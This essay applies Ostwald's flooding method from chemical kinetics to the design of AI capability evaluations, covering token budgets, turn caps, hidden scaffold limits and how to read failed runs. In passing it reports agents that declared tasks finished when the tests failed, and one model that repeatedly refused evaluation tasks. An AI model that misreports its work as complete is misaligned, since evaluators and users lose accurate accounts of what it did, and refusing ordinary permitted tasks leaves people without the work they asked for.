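# Ostwald's method of flooding as a template for isolating one input in AI capability evaluations

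## How flooding isolates one reactant

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do by scoring it on a set of tasks under stated conditions. The score depends on many inputs, meaning anything the evaluator sets or supplies that can change it. These include the model, the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts at each task, the scaffold and the token budget. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it step by step. The token budget is the maximum amount of text the model may read and write during one attempt, measured in tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text.

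Suppose an evaluator wants to measure the effect of one input, such as the choice of model. Comparing two runs that differ in model, scaffold and budget cannot isolate the model's effect. Even comparing two runs that differ only in the model can mislead, because a better model may perform much better with a large budget but only slightly better with a small one. When the effect of one input depends on the level of another, this is called an interaction.

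Nineteenth-century chemists faced a similar problem. The speed of a reaction depends on the concentrations of several substances, which all change while the reaction runs. Chemists got around this by flooding, which many textbooks call the isolation method. They supplied every reactant but one in large excess, so that only the remaining reactant's concentration changed appreciably. Textbooks attribute the method to the physical chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. No evaluation protocol is called flooding, and applying the method to AI systems is an analogy. How far the analogy holds depends on details of the chemistry, mainly what the excess does and an assumption about the mathematical form of the rate.

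### The rate law

Take a reaction in which two substances, A and B, combine to form products. Chemists write $[A]$ for the concentration of A, usually in moles per litre, abbreviated M (a mole is a fixed, very large number of molecules). The rate is the speed at which $[A]$ falls. For many reactions it follows a power law:

$$\text{rate} = k[A]^m[B]^n$$

This equation is the rate law. The rate constant $k$ is fixed for a given reaction at a given temperature. The exponent $m$ is the partial order with respect to A, which describes how strongly the rate depends on A's concentration, $[A]$. If $m = 1$, doubling $[A]$ doubles the rate. If $m = 2$, doubling $[A]$ quadruples it, and if $m = 0$, the rate does not depend on $[A]$. The exponent $n$ is the partial order with respect to B, and $m + n$ is the overall order. Partial orders are often small whole numbers, but they can also be fractional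 or negative.

The exponents have to be measured, because the balanced chemical equation does not reliably predict them. Mellor (2021), in *Chemical Statics and Dynamics*, a reprint of a 1904 textbook, gives the example of potassium persulphate reacting with potassium iodide. The equation has three reacting molecules, but the measured rate is second order. Reactions often proceed through several simpler steps, and the slow steps determine the rate.

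Not every reaction has partial orders. IUPAC's *order of reaction*, an entry in the terminology compendium of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, defines them only where a product of powers like the one above expresses "in full" how the rate depends on the concentrations.

Mixing A and B and fitting $m$ and $n$ to the reaction curve may not separate the two exponents. Suppose the experimenter starts with equal concentrations and one molecule of A reacts with one of B. Then $[A] = [B]$ at every moment, and the rate law becomes $k[A]^{m+n}$. The curve therefore determines only the sum $m + n$. A reaction with $m = 1$ and $n = 1$, for example, produces the same curve as one with $m = 2$ and $n = 0$.

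Starting with unequal amounts helps in principle, but the curve still bends because both A and B are running down, and a modest measurement error can cause part of one reactant's effect to be attributed to the other's exponent. Ostwald, in *Lehrbuch der allgemeinen Chemie*, whose second volume appeared in 1887, also warned that the standard formula becomes very inaccurate when the two starting amounts are close, because it multiplies everything by the small difference between them, and that difference contains the errors in both amounts.

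### The procedure

Flooding keeps the concentration of one reactant, B, nearly constant. The experimenter supplies so much B that the reaction can use up only a small fraction of it. *Isolation Method*, a Davidson College teaching page, gives the example of bromomethane reacting with hydroxide in water. If the reaction starts with 0.00100 M bromomethane and 0.100 M hydroxide, 0.099 M hydroxide remains when the bromomethane has gone. This 1% change is often no larger than the measurement error.

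So $[B]$ stays practically where it began, and the factor $[B]^n$ is just a number. It can merge with the rate constant:

$$\text{rate} = k'[A]^m, \qquad k' = k[B]^n$$

The reaction of two substances now behaves like a reaction of one. If $m = 1$, chemists call the kinetics pseudo-first-order and $k'$ a pseudo-first-order rate constant. The prefix "pseudo" indicates that $k'$ depends on the chosen concentration of B as well as on the reaction itself.

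The experimenter then finds $m$ from how $[A]$ changes over time. If $m = 0$, $[A]$ falls linearly. If $m = 1$, $\ln[A]$ falls linearly with slope $-k'$. If $m = 2$, $1/[A]$ rises linearly. The experimenter plots all three against time and chooses the value of $m$ whose plot is straightest.

This only works if the run is long enough. Suppose three reactions, of order zero, one and two, start at the same rate, which would use up all of A in 100 seconds if it stayed constant. After 10 seconds they have 90.0%, 90.5% and 90.9% of A left, which few instruments could tell apart. After 100 seconds they have 0%, 37% and 50% left, which are easy to tell apart. McCormick, in *Kinetics Review*, advises following a reaction for at least three half-lives (a half-life is the time it takes for half of the substance to disappear), but not much longer, since slower follow-on reactions can bend the plot at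 late times. Taking more frequent readings within a short run does not usually help.

That leaves $n$. The experimenter repeats the run at a different level of B, still in large excess, and gets a different $k'$. Taking logarithms of $k' = k[B]^n$ gives

$$\ln k' = \ln k + n\ln[B]$$

so a plot of $\ln k'$ against $\ln[B]$ is a straight line with slope $n$, and its intercept yields the true rate constant $k$. Two levels of B are the minimum. The University of Wisconsin's *D32.5 Flooding Method* uses two, and reads $n$ from the ratio of the two values of $k'$. But any two points lie on a straight line, so two levels can never reveal that the line was really a curve. A third level can.

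The experimenter can also find $n$ by swapping the roles, flooding with A and reading B's order from its own time course as it runs down. Mellor describes this version for three reactants, each in turn kept scarce against an excess of the other two. Mellor values it because it determines the action of each component separately, so the experimenter can trace a disturbance to its origin. The swap is not always possible, though. In McCormick's example, the experimenter follows one substance by how much light it absorbs. Absorbance is proportional to concentration only while the solution is dilute, so that substance has to stay scarce in every run. The experimenter must then find the orders of the others by changing their concentrations while keeping them in excess.

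Flooding with B keeps its concentration constant during the run, so B has the same influence on the rate at the end as at the beginning. The rate can still depend on how much B is used. If $n = 1$, doubling an already large excess of B still doubles the rate. If adding more B no longer changes the rate, the reaction has $n = 0$ over that range, which is a finding about the reaction rather than part of the method.

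### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Let $k = 0.5$ per molar per second, with $m = n = 1$, and let A start at 0.001 M in every run. The experimenter does not know $k$, $m$ or $n$ and makes three runs, with B at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 M.

In the run at 0.1 M, $[A]$ falls to 0.0005 M after 13.9 seconds, to 0.00025 M after 27.7 seconds and to 0.000125 M after 41.6 seconds. Each halving takes the same time, so $\ln[A]$ drops by 0.693 in each interval and its plot against time is straight, which means $m = 1$. The slope is $-0.693/13.9$, or $-0.05$ per second, so $k' = 0.05$ per second. The plots for the other two runs are also straight, but steeper.

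| $[B]$ at the start (M) | Excess over A | $k'$ (per second) | Half-life of A (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100-fold | 0.05 | 13.9 |
| 0.2 | 200-fold | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.4 | 400-fold | 0.2 | 3.5 |

$[B]$ and $k'$ both increase fourfold from the lowest level of B to the highest. The slope of $\ln k'$ against $\ln [B]$ is $\ln 4/\ln 4 = 1$, so $n = 1$. Dividing any $k'$ by its $[B]$ gives $k = 0.5$.

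With the same starting value, the $k'$ column would have been 0.05, 0.2, 0.8 if $n$ were 2, and 0.05 at all three levels if $n$ were 0. If the values had been 0.05, 0.1, 0.12, the slope would have been 1 between the lower two levels and only about 0.26 between the upper two. No single $n$ describes such a reaction, but an experimenter who had stopped after the first two runs would have reported $n = 1$ and seen no sign of a problem.

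### How large the excess has to be

The concentration of B is never perfectly constant, because the reaction consumes B along with A. If each molecule of A reacts with one molecule of B, then by the time 90% of A has reacted, the reaction has used up 9% of B at a tenfold excess, 4.5% at a twentyfold excess, and 0.9% at a hundredfold excess.

What does this do to the result? For $m = n = 1$, the slope of the $\ln[A]$ plot at any moment is $-k$ times the *current* $[B]$. As B runs down the slope slackens, and the line that should be straight sags a little. The exact solution for unequal starting amounts, with the subscript 0 marking starting values, is

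$$kt = \frac{1}{[B]_0-[A]_0}\,\ln\frac{[A]_0[B]}{[B]_0[A]}$$

We can use it to calculate how much an experimenter would underestimate $k'$ by ignoring the sag and drawing a straight line from the start of the run to the point where 90% of A has gone.

| Excess of B at the start | Fall in $[B]$ when 90% of A has reacted | Shortfall in $k'$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9% | 6.2% |
| 20-fold | 4.5% | 3.1% |
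| 50-fold | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 100-fold | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The errors grow with the order in B. If $n = 2$, a 9% fall in $[B]$ cuts the momentary $k'$ by 17%.

They also bias the estimate of $n$, because the shortfall is worse at the lower level of B than at the higher one. Two runs at tenfold and twentyfold excess would give a slope of about 1.05 when the true value is 1. Two runs at a hundredfold and two hundredfold would give 1.004. Davidson College tells students to use at least a twentyfold stoichiometric excess, and preferably fifty- or a hundredfold. The figures above support this rule, since the depletion of B is about as large as ordinary laboratory error at twentyfold and well below it at a hundredfold. Davidson College also tells students to round the slope to the nearest whole number, which removes an error like 0.05. Rounding is defensible because chemists have good reason to expect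 whole-number orders in a reaction of that type. Without such a reason, a slope of 1.05 can't be rounded to 1, and the bias remains.

The rule requires a *stoichiometric* excess because reactants do not always react one for one. Davidson College's exercise uses nitric oxide and oxygen, which react two to one. One syringe holds nitric oxide at 0.000409 M and the other holds oxygen at 0.0409 M. When equal volumes are mixed, the oxygen is a hundred times as concentrated as the nitric oxide. Each oxygen molecule reacts with two of nitric oxide, so the stoichiometric excess is two hundredfold, and the oxygen concentration falls by only half a percent once all the nitric oxide has reacted.

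Increasing the excess also has drawbacks. Adding more B speeds up the reaction. In the worked example, half of A is gone within 3.5 seconds at the highest level of B, which is already awkward to measure with a stopwatch and a pipette. Starting with less A instead leaves less of the substance being measured. The concentration of B also cannot exceed that of the solution it comes in. Ostwald noted that adding more of the same solution increases the total volume as well, so the effective concentration approaches a ceiling. In the gas experiment, the same dilution means that changing the proportions of the two gases changes *both* starting concentrations. This does limited harm when the reaction is pseudo-first-order, because $k'$ comes from the shape of the decay and does not depend on the starting amount of A.

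Flooding steadies the substances that the experimenter puts in, but the reaction also makes new ones, and these can affect its speed however large the excess. Ostwald's example is methyl acetate, which breaks down in water into acetic acid and methyl alcohol, and does so faster when acid is present. The little acetic acid that forms makes no noticeable difference if the experimenter has added strong hydrochloric acid, but if the added acid is acetic acid, the reaction makes more of its own accelerator as it goes. Ostwald had to add a term for this to the equation.

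### Why A's order comes out the same at every level of B

The procedure finds $m$ at one level of B and then speaks of *the* order in A, as though the level had made no difference. What licenses that? Take logarithms of the whole rate law:

$$\ln(\text{rate}) = \ln k + m\ln[A] + n\ln[B]$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a given change in $[B]$ adds the same amount to $\ln(\text{rate})$ whatever $[A]$ is. Plotting $\ln(\text{rate})$ against $\ln[A]$ at several fixed values of $[B]$ therefore gives parallel lines, each with slope $m$. Any value of $[B]$ will do for finding $m$, as long as it stays constant.

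This argument depends on the rate being a product. Finding the order in A does not require the full power law, only that the rate be some function of $[A]$ multiplied by some function of $[B]$. Suppose a reaction obeys $\text{rate} = [A](k_0 + k_1[B])$ because A can react with or without B. Then A's order is 1 at every level of B, but B no longer has a single order. The slope of log rate against log $[B]$ is near 0 when B is scarce enough for the route without B to dominate, and rises towards 1 as $[B]$ increases.

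A rate law that does not factor at all is a different matter. Take

$$\text{rate} = k_1[A] + k_2[A]^2[B]$$

where A can react alone, or two molecules of A can react with one of B. At a level of B where the second term is a tenth of the first, the order in A is about 1.09. Raise $[B]$ a hundredfold at the same $[A]$, so that the second term is ten times the first, and the order is about 1.91. An experimenter who flooded only at the high level would report something very close to second order. That would be a correct description of the reaction at that level, and a wrong one of the reaction in general. Nothing within the single flooded run would give the mistake away, and only runs at more than one level of B can detect such an interaction.

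Even the well-behaved product law contains an interaction of a sort, because the amount that a change in $[A]$ adds to the rate depends on $[B]$. In the worked example, with A at 0.001 M, the rate is 0.00005 M per second when B is at 0.1 M and 0.0002 M per second when B is at 0.4 M. Doubling $[A]$ therefore adds 0.00005 M per second in the first case and 0.0002 M per second in the second, but it doubles the rate in both. When chemists claim to have isolated A's effect, they mean this ratio, which does not depend on B.

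Ostwald's measurements on methyl acetate show a real reaction that behaves very nearly as the method assumes. He mixed 1 cubic centimetre of the ester with 10 of hydrochloric acid, made the mixture up to 15 with water, and followed the breakdown by titration (measuring how much alkali a sample neutralised). He then ran a second series with a tenth of the acid. Water was in excess throughout, and the acid speeds up the reaction without being consumed, so both stayed constant. The ester followed the first-order law in both series, so the tenfold change in the acid did not change the ester's order. In the weaker acid, over readings from 300 to 4,320 minutes, the rate constant stayed between 0.000220 and 0.000227 per minute (in common logarithms). His first two readings in the stronger acid give about 0.0021. Ostwald described the drop as "about" a tenth, and on these figures it is a factor of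 9.4, which makes the acid's partial order 0.97.

Mellor offers the reaction between potassium ferricyanide and potassium iodide as an example of how this reasoning fails when $k$, the supposed constant, varies with the concentrations. By one method of analysis the reaction comes out as first order in ferricyanide, but at other concentrations it comes out as second order. Donnan and Le Rossignol's 1903 experiments pointed to an overall order of five, two in ferricyanide and three in iodide. Mellor points out that simultaneous collisions of even three molecules are much rarer than collisions of two, so a reaction with a high apparent order is probably proceeding by a less direct path, and the simple product may describe it only over a limited range.

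### The method of initial rates

The method of initial rates is an alternative to flooding that doesn't require any reactant to be in excess. The experimenter measures the slope at the very beginning, before the concentrations have changed much or products have accumulated to interfere. To find $m$, the experimenter then repeats the run with twice the starting $[A]$ and the same starting $[B]$, and compares the two slopes by taking their ratio.

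The weak point, as Davidson College notes, is the slope itself. In the worked example at 0.1 M of B, the first 5% of A disappears in about one second. If each reading of $[A]$ has an error of 1% of the starting value, a rate computed from that 5% change is uncertain by about 28%. If the reaction is already known to be first order, two readings with the same error taken three half-lives apart fix $k'$ to about 4%. The short run also can't establish the order of the reaction in time. *Determination of Mechanism in Chemistry*, an online text from the College of Saint Benedict and Saint John's University, notes that an exponential curve that fits the entire course of the reaction confirms first-order behaviour and gives the rate constant, whereas at low conversion the plot looks straight whatever the order is.

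### Ostwald's part in it

Teaching notes from Mustansiriyah University (2021) call the procedure "Ostwald's Isolation method". Textbooks commonly attribute it to Ostwald, and his own writing partly supports this.

Ostwald stated the principle in the chapter on chemical kinetics in his 1887 volume. A reaction follows the first-order law, he wrote, when only one substance changes or when only one substance's change matters. The second case occurs when a reaction needs several substances, but all except one are present in such large quantities that the reaction doesn't materially change their amounts. He thought most, if not all, of the reactions he had discussed up to that point were of this second kind. One was the splitting of cane sugar in acid solution, which Wilhelmy studied in 1850 in the oldest work in the field. The sugar takes up water as it splits, but the solution contains so much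 water that the amount barely changes.

Ostwald was also disputing a proposal by J. H. van 't Hoff, who had recently classified reactions by the number of molecules that take part. Van 't Hoff then had to explain why some reactions of two or three molecules followed the first-order law, the law for one molecule. Ostwald argued that the time course depends on which quantities change, not on the number of molecules. To support this, he took the equation for two reacting substances and let the amount of one grow very large relative to the other, which reduced the equation to the first-order law.

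But the chapter presents all this as a condition under which a law holds. It doesn't name the arrangement or explain how to find partial orders one at a time. Mellor cites Ostwald by name for a different technique, from an 1888 paper, which compares how long a reaction takes to convert the same fraction of its starting material from different initial concentrations. If the times are equal, the reaction is first order. Ostwald didn't claim the experiment as his own. He credited Harcourt and Esson among his examples of the first-order law. Their permanganate experiments, reported in 1866, had used a large excess of oxalic acid two decades before his book.

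## Which inputs of an evaluation can be supplied in excess

To apply Ostwald's method, an evaluator first lists every input to a run, then asks whether the run could have more of each one than it needs. A run can have more tokens than it needs, but the question makes no sense for the wording of a prompt. The answer also depends on what the excess is for, because an excess can keep an input constant while the result still depends on its level.

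### Constancy and plateau

In the worked example above, flooding kept B nearly constant during each run, yet $k'$ still rose fourfold between the smallest excess of B and the largest. An input's level stops mattering only on a plateau, a range where adding more of it no longer changes the result appreciably. Chemists call this zero order. For example, once alcohol is plentiful relative to the liver enzyme that breaks it down, every enzyme molecule is occupied, and more alcohol doesn't speed up the reaction.

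Evaluators usually want the score on the plateau, where a larger budget no longer raises it. A chemist can accept a $k'$ that depends on $[B]$, because dividing it by $[B]^n$ gives $k$. But if a model solves 30% of the tasks with 200,000 tokens per attempt, no known law converts this into its score with 2 million. Holding the budget constant at an arbitrary level therefore gives a result that applies only to that budget. This is enough for a company that will only pay two dollars per task, but not for someone asking what the model can do.

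Comparing models makes the problem worse, since a token budget that is ample for one model can be too small for another. On version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run and Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Giving both models a budget chosen to suit Opus 5 might lower only Sonnet 5's score.

B's concentration affects the reaction rate at every moment, whereas a token budget often has no effect until it is used up and the run stops. In this way the budget resembles a limiting reagent, the reactant that runs out first and so caps how much product can form. Results can plateau as the budget grows because a larger budget would usually make no difference to a run that finishes with tokens to spare. The exception is when the agent can see its remaining budget and adjusts its work to fit.

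### Why a score is not like a rate

The analogy is weak here because, unlike a reaction rate, which is a physical quantity governed by a rate law, a score is a bounded, noisy average over different kinds of tasks.

Because a score can't exceed 100%, a model that solves 60% of the tasks can't double its score, whatever the evaluator supplies. A score curve that flattens near 100% may only mean that the benchmark has too few hard tasks. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because all the latest models solved them in all five attempts.

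Evaluation scores are also noisy. Ostwald's rate constants for methyl acetate in the weaker acid stayed within about 3% of one another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a set of software repair tasks and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Some of this variation remained even with the models' sampling randomness set to zero. With this much noise, a curve could easily look flat while the underlying score rises by two points.

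The averaging is probably the hardest of these problems to fix. The molecules of A in a flask are all alike, but the tasks in a benchmark can differ widely. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models long chains of programming requests, each building on the agent's own earlier code. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45.8% of its runs where the task was to speed up a software library, but only 1.3% where it was to update a program through successive versions of a standard. Its overall score of 17.8% describes neither kind of work. If a larger budget raised that score, the size of the increase would depend on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contained.

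Statistical models can undo part of the averaging. NIST, the US standards institute, used one to estimate the difficulty of individual test items from the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. But a statistical model describes the data it was fitted to and doesn't supply the missing rate law.

### Sorting the inputs

Consumable inputs are used up as a model works on a task. They include tokens, turns, tool calls, clock time, attempts and context space, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits*, a guide to its evaluation software Inspect, covers limits on clock time, working time, messages, tokens, turns and cost. Inspect still scores a run that hits a limit, but nearly always as incorrect, so a shortage looks like a lack of ability in the final score.

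Evaluators need to check what each limit counts. In Inspect, a turn is one call to the model, while a message can be a model response, an instruction or the output of a tool. A limit of 30 messages therefore allows about 14 turns if the agent makes one tool call per turn. The token limit applies to the whole run, and a separate setting caps the length of each response.

Some consumables cannot be increased freely. The model and the server limit context space, much as the strength of Ostwald's added solution limited concentration. Increasing the number of attempts is a problem because it changes what the score means. In the *Multi-step SWE* experiment, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its runs but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four tries. An evaluator should choose the number of attempts to fit the question and report that number.

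For graded settings, more is not always better. Worked examples in the prompt use context space. Higher reasoning effort makes a model write more before it answers, which can cause a shortage of tokens. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, so it makes no sense to ask whether a run has enough of it.

Setting reasoning to "high" doesn't guarantee that a model will use many reasoning tokens. In UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the evaluators chose that setting for every model that had the option, yet two models used scarcely any.

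Categorical inputs, such as the prompt wording, scaffold, grader and model, have no quantity to increase, so the evaluator can only hold them fixed or vary them deliberately. They still affect which inputs are in excess, because changing the scaffold can change how quickly the consumables run out. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran the same models in three scaffolds. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and solved 48% of the tasks, while OpenCode used about 1.15 million and solved 50%. Part of the gap in token use may come from how each scaffold counts tokens. Even so, a token budget that is generous for Goose could be far too small for OpenCode.

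| Input | What "excess" would mean | How a shortage or fault shows in the logs | What to do where excess has no meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumable** | | | |
| Token budget | More tokens than the longest useful run needs | Token use at its ceiling | |
| Turns and tool calls | A cap above the highest count any run reaches | Count equal to the cap, or a rejected call | |
| Clock time | A timeout well beyond the slowest useful run | Timeout, often in the middle of a step | |
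| Context space | A window larger than the longest transcript | Overflow errors, or earlier text dropped | At the model's ceiling, fix the window and the rule for dropping text |
| Attempts | Enough that another try solves no new tasks | Tasks solved on some tries and not others | Fix the number and report it |
| **Graded** | | | |
| Reasoning effort | None | Few reasoning tokens despite a high setting | Choose a level and check actual use |
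| Temperature | None | No shortage to see, only scatter between runs | Fix one value and repeat the runs |
| Worked examples | None | Answers in the wrong format | Fix the number and the text |
| **Categorical** | | | |
| Prompt wording | None | Refusals or misread instructions | Fix it, or test several wordings |
| Scaffold | None | Failed tool calls, or stops at the scaffold's own limits | Fix the version and list its limits |
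| Grader | None | Correct work marked wrong | Fix it and check a sample by hand |
| Model | None | An unexpected version name | Fix the version, unless the model is the input under study |

### Reading a failed run

An agent that fails a coding task may have run out of tokens, turns or time, or it may have lacked the skill. The score is zero in every case, but evaluators can often use the logs to tell the cases apart. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, Inspect stores the limit that halted each attempt, the number of turns, the tokens used, the token ceiling, the total time, the working time and any error.

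Vats and Golev published an example of each type of failure in their runs. They allowed 900 seconds per run, and the two scaffolds in these examples also had a 40-turn cap.

| Task | What the log recorded | First reading |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a text adventure game | 40 turns, 296 seconds | Out of turns, with time to spare |
| Find feature flags in C code | 28 turns, timeout at 943 seconds | Out of time, with turns to spare |
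| Train word embeddings | 10 turns, 237 seconds, agent stopped without claiming success | Gave up with turns and time left |
| Simulate a sampling method | 18 turns, agent declared the task finished, tests failed | Wrong solution submitted as complete |
| Repair a broken Python installer | No productive turns, scaffold exited during setup | Never started |
| Build a system image | Stopped after 6 seconds on a processor quota | Infrastructure fault |

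They set no token budget. If they had, a run stopped by it would have used all its tokens but still had turns and time left.

The classification checks first for crashes and timeouts, then for the turn cap, and then for whether the agent declared the task finished. The order matters because a run can fit more than one description. In one set of 50 runs, 8 reached the turn cap, but the final table lists only 6 under that heading because the other 2 had also crashed.

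Timeouts should be checked, since a slow model server can cause them. Inspect's working time leaves out most of the time spent waiting, for example for a busy server. If a run hit a 30-minute limit after 5 minutes of working time, the server is more likely to be the cause than the agent. *SpecPath* (2026), a test of coding agents, sets a rule for this in advance. Attempts that the model provider cut short can be repeated up to three times on the same budget, while an agent's own timeout counts as a failure.

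Benchmarks differ widely in how often a limit ends a run. In *CTFusion* (2026), which tests agents on security puzzles, 45% of the failed attempts on one puzzle set had reached a cost cap of about three dollars. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, 2.4% of all attempts failed at a time or step limit. The limit reached first can also differ between models on the same tasks. In *Codoku* (2026), a set of programming puzzles, 784 runs exhausted a budget: 694 ran out of time, 56 out of requests and 34 out of money. Claude Opus 5 accounted for all 34 runs that ran out of money and none of the 56 that ran out of requests.

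Hitting a limit doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure. In UK AISI's transcript study, an attempt ended only when the agent found the answer, overflowed its context window or used 2.5 million tokens, so essentially every failure ended at a limit. But in about 30% of one model's attempts, nearly all of its messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", and a larger budget would have produced more refusals.

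An agent that fails without reaching a limit doesn't necessarily lack skill either. In the *Multi-step SWE* runs, only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time budget. In about half of the failed steps, the agent reported the work complete and mentioned no problem. Zeng and colleagues conclude that these runs can't show whether a larger budget would help, since the agents seldom used up the one they had. Defects in the task also cause some failures. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and fixing them raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points.

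The log suggests which input is limiting, meaning that a shortage of it holds the score down. To confirm this, the evaluator has to supply more of that input and see whether the score rises.

### When a hidden cap makes a larger budget look useless

This test can mislead when a second limit sits just behind the first. Say an agent uses 10,000 tokens per turn. (In practice the figure tends to grow, because the model rereads a lengthening transcript.) With a token budget $B$ and a turn cap $T$, an unfinished run stops after

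$$\min\left(T,\ \frac{B}{10{,}000}\right)$$

turns. The evaluator raises the budget but doesn't know that the scaffold has a cap of 40 turns. The scores below are invented.

| Token budget | Turn cap | Turns in an unfinished run | Tokens used by then | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 40 | 20 | 200,000 | 20% |
| 400,000 | 40 | 40 | 400,000 | 34% |
| 800,000 | 40 | 40 | 400,000 | 34% |
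| 1,600,000 | 40 | 40 | 400,000 | 34% |
| 1,600,000 | 160 | 160 | 1,600,000 | 48% |

The token column shows that the runs stopped using more tokens when the budget went up, so it would be a mistake to read the first four rows as a plateau beginning at 400,000 tokens. Every unfinished run also has exactly 40 turns.

In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured a real case that is harder to spot. Their agents, built on small language models, wrote Python code to inspect a list of items and choose a valuable selection under a weight limit. The agents' variables persisted between turns in training, but the software wiped them after every turn in the test. With at most 25 tool calls per turn, the agents averaged 7% of the best possible value. The 40-turn limit ended 23 of the 25 runs, so allowing more turns seemed the obvious remedy.

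Raising the turn limit didn't help. On the same 20 tasks, the score was 0.076 with 40 turns, 0.058 with 80 and 0.088 with 160, even though the longer runs also had more clock time. Keeping the limit at 40 turns but raising the cap on tool calls per turn from 25 to 80 increased the score to 0.61.

The agents needed about 50 inspections and tried to make them all in one turn. The cap cut them off at 25, the software erased the partial record, and the agents started over. They averaged 681 inspections per run, 96% of them repeats. The turn limit ended the runs, but the limiting input was the number of calls allowed per turn. The cap's effect also depended on another input, because it did much less harm when the variables were preserved, with a score of 0.66 at 25 calls. On two other tasks the agents rarely or never reached the cap, and May and colleagues found no comparable collapse.

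Hidden caps often come from the scaffold. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, the task files allow 25 turns, but each scaffold runs its own loop inside a single benchmark step. One scaffold stops that loop after 30 iterations or 300 seconds, and another has only a 1,200-second timeout. Raising the 25-turn limit does not change these inner limits. A missing cap can be just as confusing. OpenCode had no turn cap in Vats and Golev's experiment, so runs that would have run out of turns in another scaffold appear as timeouts or crashes.

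It is better to start with every consumable in large excess, as a chemist would, and then lower them one at a time until the score drops. Raising limits one at a time from a tight start works poorly because, if two limits bind at the same point, raising either one alone does nothing. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench did something similar to the chemist's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with a lot of spare time, memory and processing power, then looked for reasonable settings that left the scores unchanged. They settled on an eight-hour timeout, which leading models rarely or never reach. Even then, Sonnet 5 sometimes ran into timeouts and a separate limit on output tokens.

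Reporting the highest usage in any run is an easy way to show that a cap didn't constrain the model. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) gives a limit of 40 turns and reports that Claude finished in 3 to 9 turns and GPT-4.1 in 3 to 28. The limit didn't constrain either model on those tasks, though a model that worked in smaller steps might reach it.

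## Setting a token budget that does not limit the score

The token budget is the input most like a reactant that a chemist can flood, because the evaluator can raise it almost at will. A chemist can calculate the necessary excess from the proportions in which the reactants combine, but nobody knows the proportions for tokens and solved tasks, so the evaluator has to experiment by raising the budget until the score stops improving.

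In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test and changed only the maximum length of each answer. A cap of 256 tokens cut off 59% of the answers, and the model scored 52%. At 512 tokens the cap cut off 3% and the score was 92%. At 1,024 tokens it cut off 0.2% and the score was 93%. Raising the cap to 4,096 changed seven final answers, none of them from wrong to right.

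The average answer length is a poor guide to the cap. Answers on the plateau averaged about 290 tokens, but a cap of 512 still cut off some of the longest ones. The right cap also depends on the model's settings. When Verma turned on the model's reasoning mode, a cap of 256 tokens left no room for an answer after the reasoning, and the score fell to 8%.

### The procedure for agents

Agents need far more tokens than this, and their needs vary more from task to task. The procedure is as follows:

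1. Choose a sample of tasks that includes the longest ones. Run the model on each task several times with a cap far above the usual one, and lift the turn caps and timeouts too, so that they don't stop a run first.
2. For each run, record how many tokens the agent had used when it first solved the task.
3. Plot the percentage of runs solved against tokens used, with tokens on a logarithmic scale.
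4. Measure the slope of the curve at the cap.
5. If the curve is still rising, raise the cap and repeat. If that costs too much, report the score as a lower bound and state that the curve had not reached a plateau.

One set of long runs can replace many sets of shorter ones. An agent that solves a task after 3 million tokens would have failed with a cap of 2 million and succeeded with a cap of 4 million. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, warns in a note on capability metrics (2026) that this works only if the agent's behaviour depends only on what has happened so far. If the agent adjusts its work to a budget it can see, each budget needs its own runs. METR would ideally tell agents their budget, but doesn't know how much difference this makes in practice.

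For the slope, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}(2)}$$

Here $y$ is the score in percentage points. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is $\log_{10}(2) \approx 0.301$ of a tenfold increase, so dividing the gain over the last doubling by $\log_{10}(2)$ gives the slope in points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 as a plateau.

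In this invented example, an evaluator runs a model five times on each of 100 tasks with a cap of 8 million tokens. The score is still rising steeply at that cap, so the evaluator repeats the runs with a cap of 32 million. For simplicity, suppose the two sets of runs are identical up to 8 million tokens.

| Tokens used (millions) | Runs solved, out of 500 | Score | Slope over the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
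| 1 | 200 | 40.0% | |
| 2 | 235 | 47.0% | 23.3 |
| 4 | 260 | 52.0% | 16.6 |
| 8 | 275 | 55.0% | 10.0 |
| 16 | 281 | 56.2% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 282 | 56.4% | 0.7 |

The slope at 32 million tokens is below 1, so the search can stop. The main evaluation could use 16 million, which lowers the score by only 0.2 points. Verma recommends choosing the cap this way, by taking the smallest one whose score is within a stated tolerance of the plateau and then confirming it on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Verma would repeat the calibration whenever the model, prompt format, task or reasoning mode changes.

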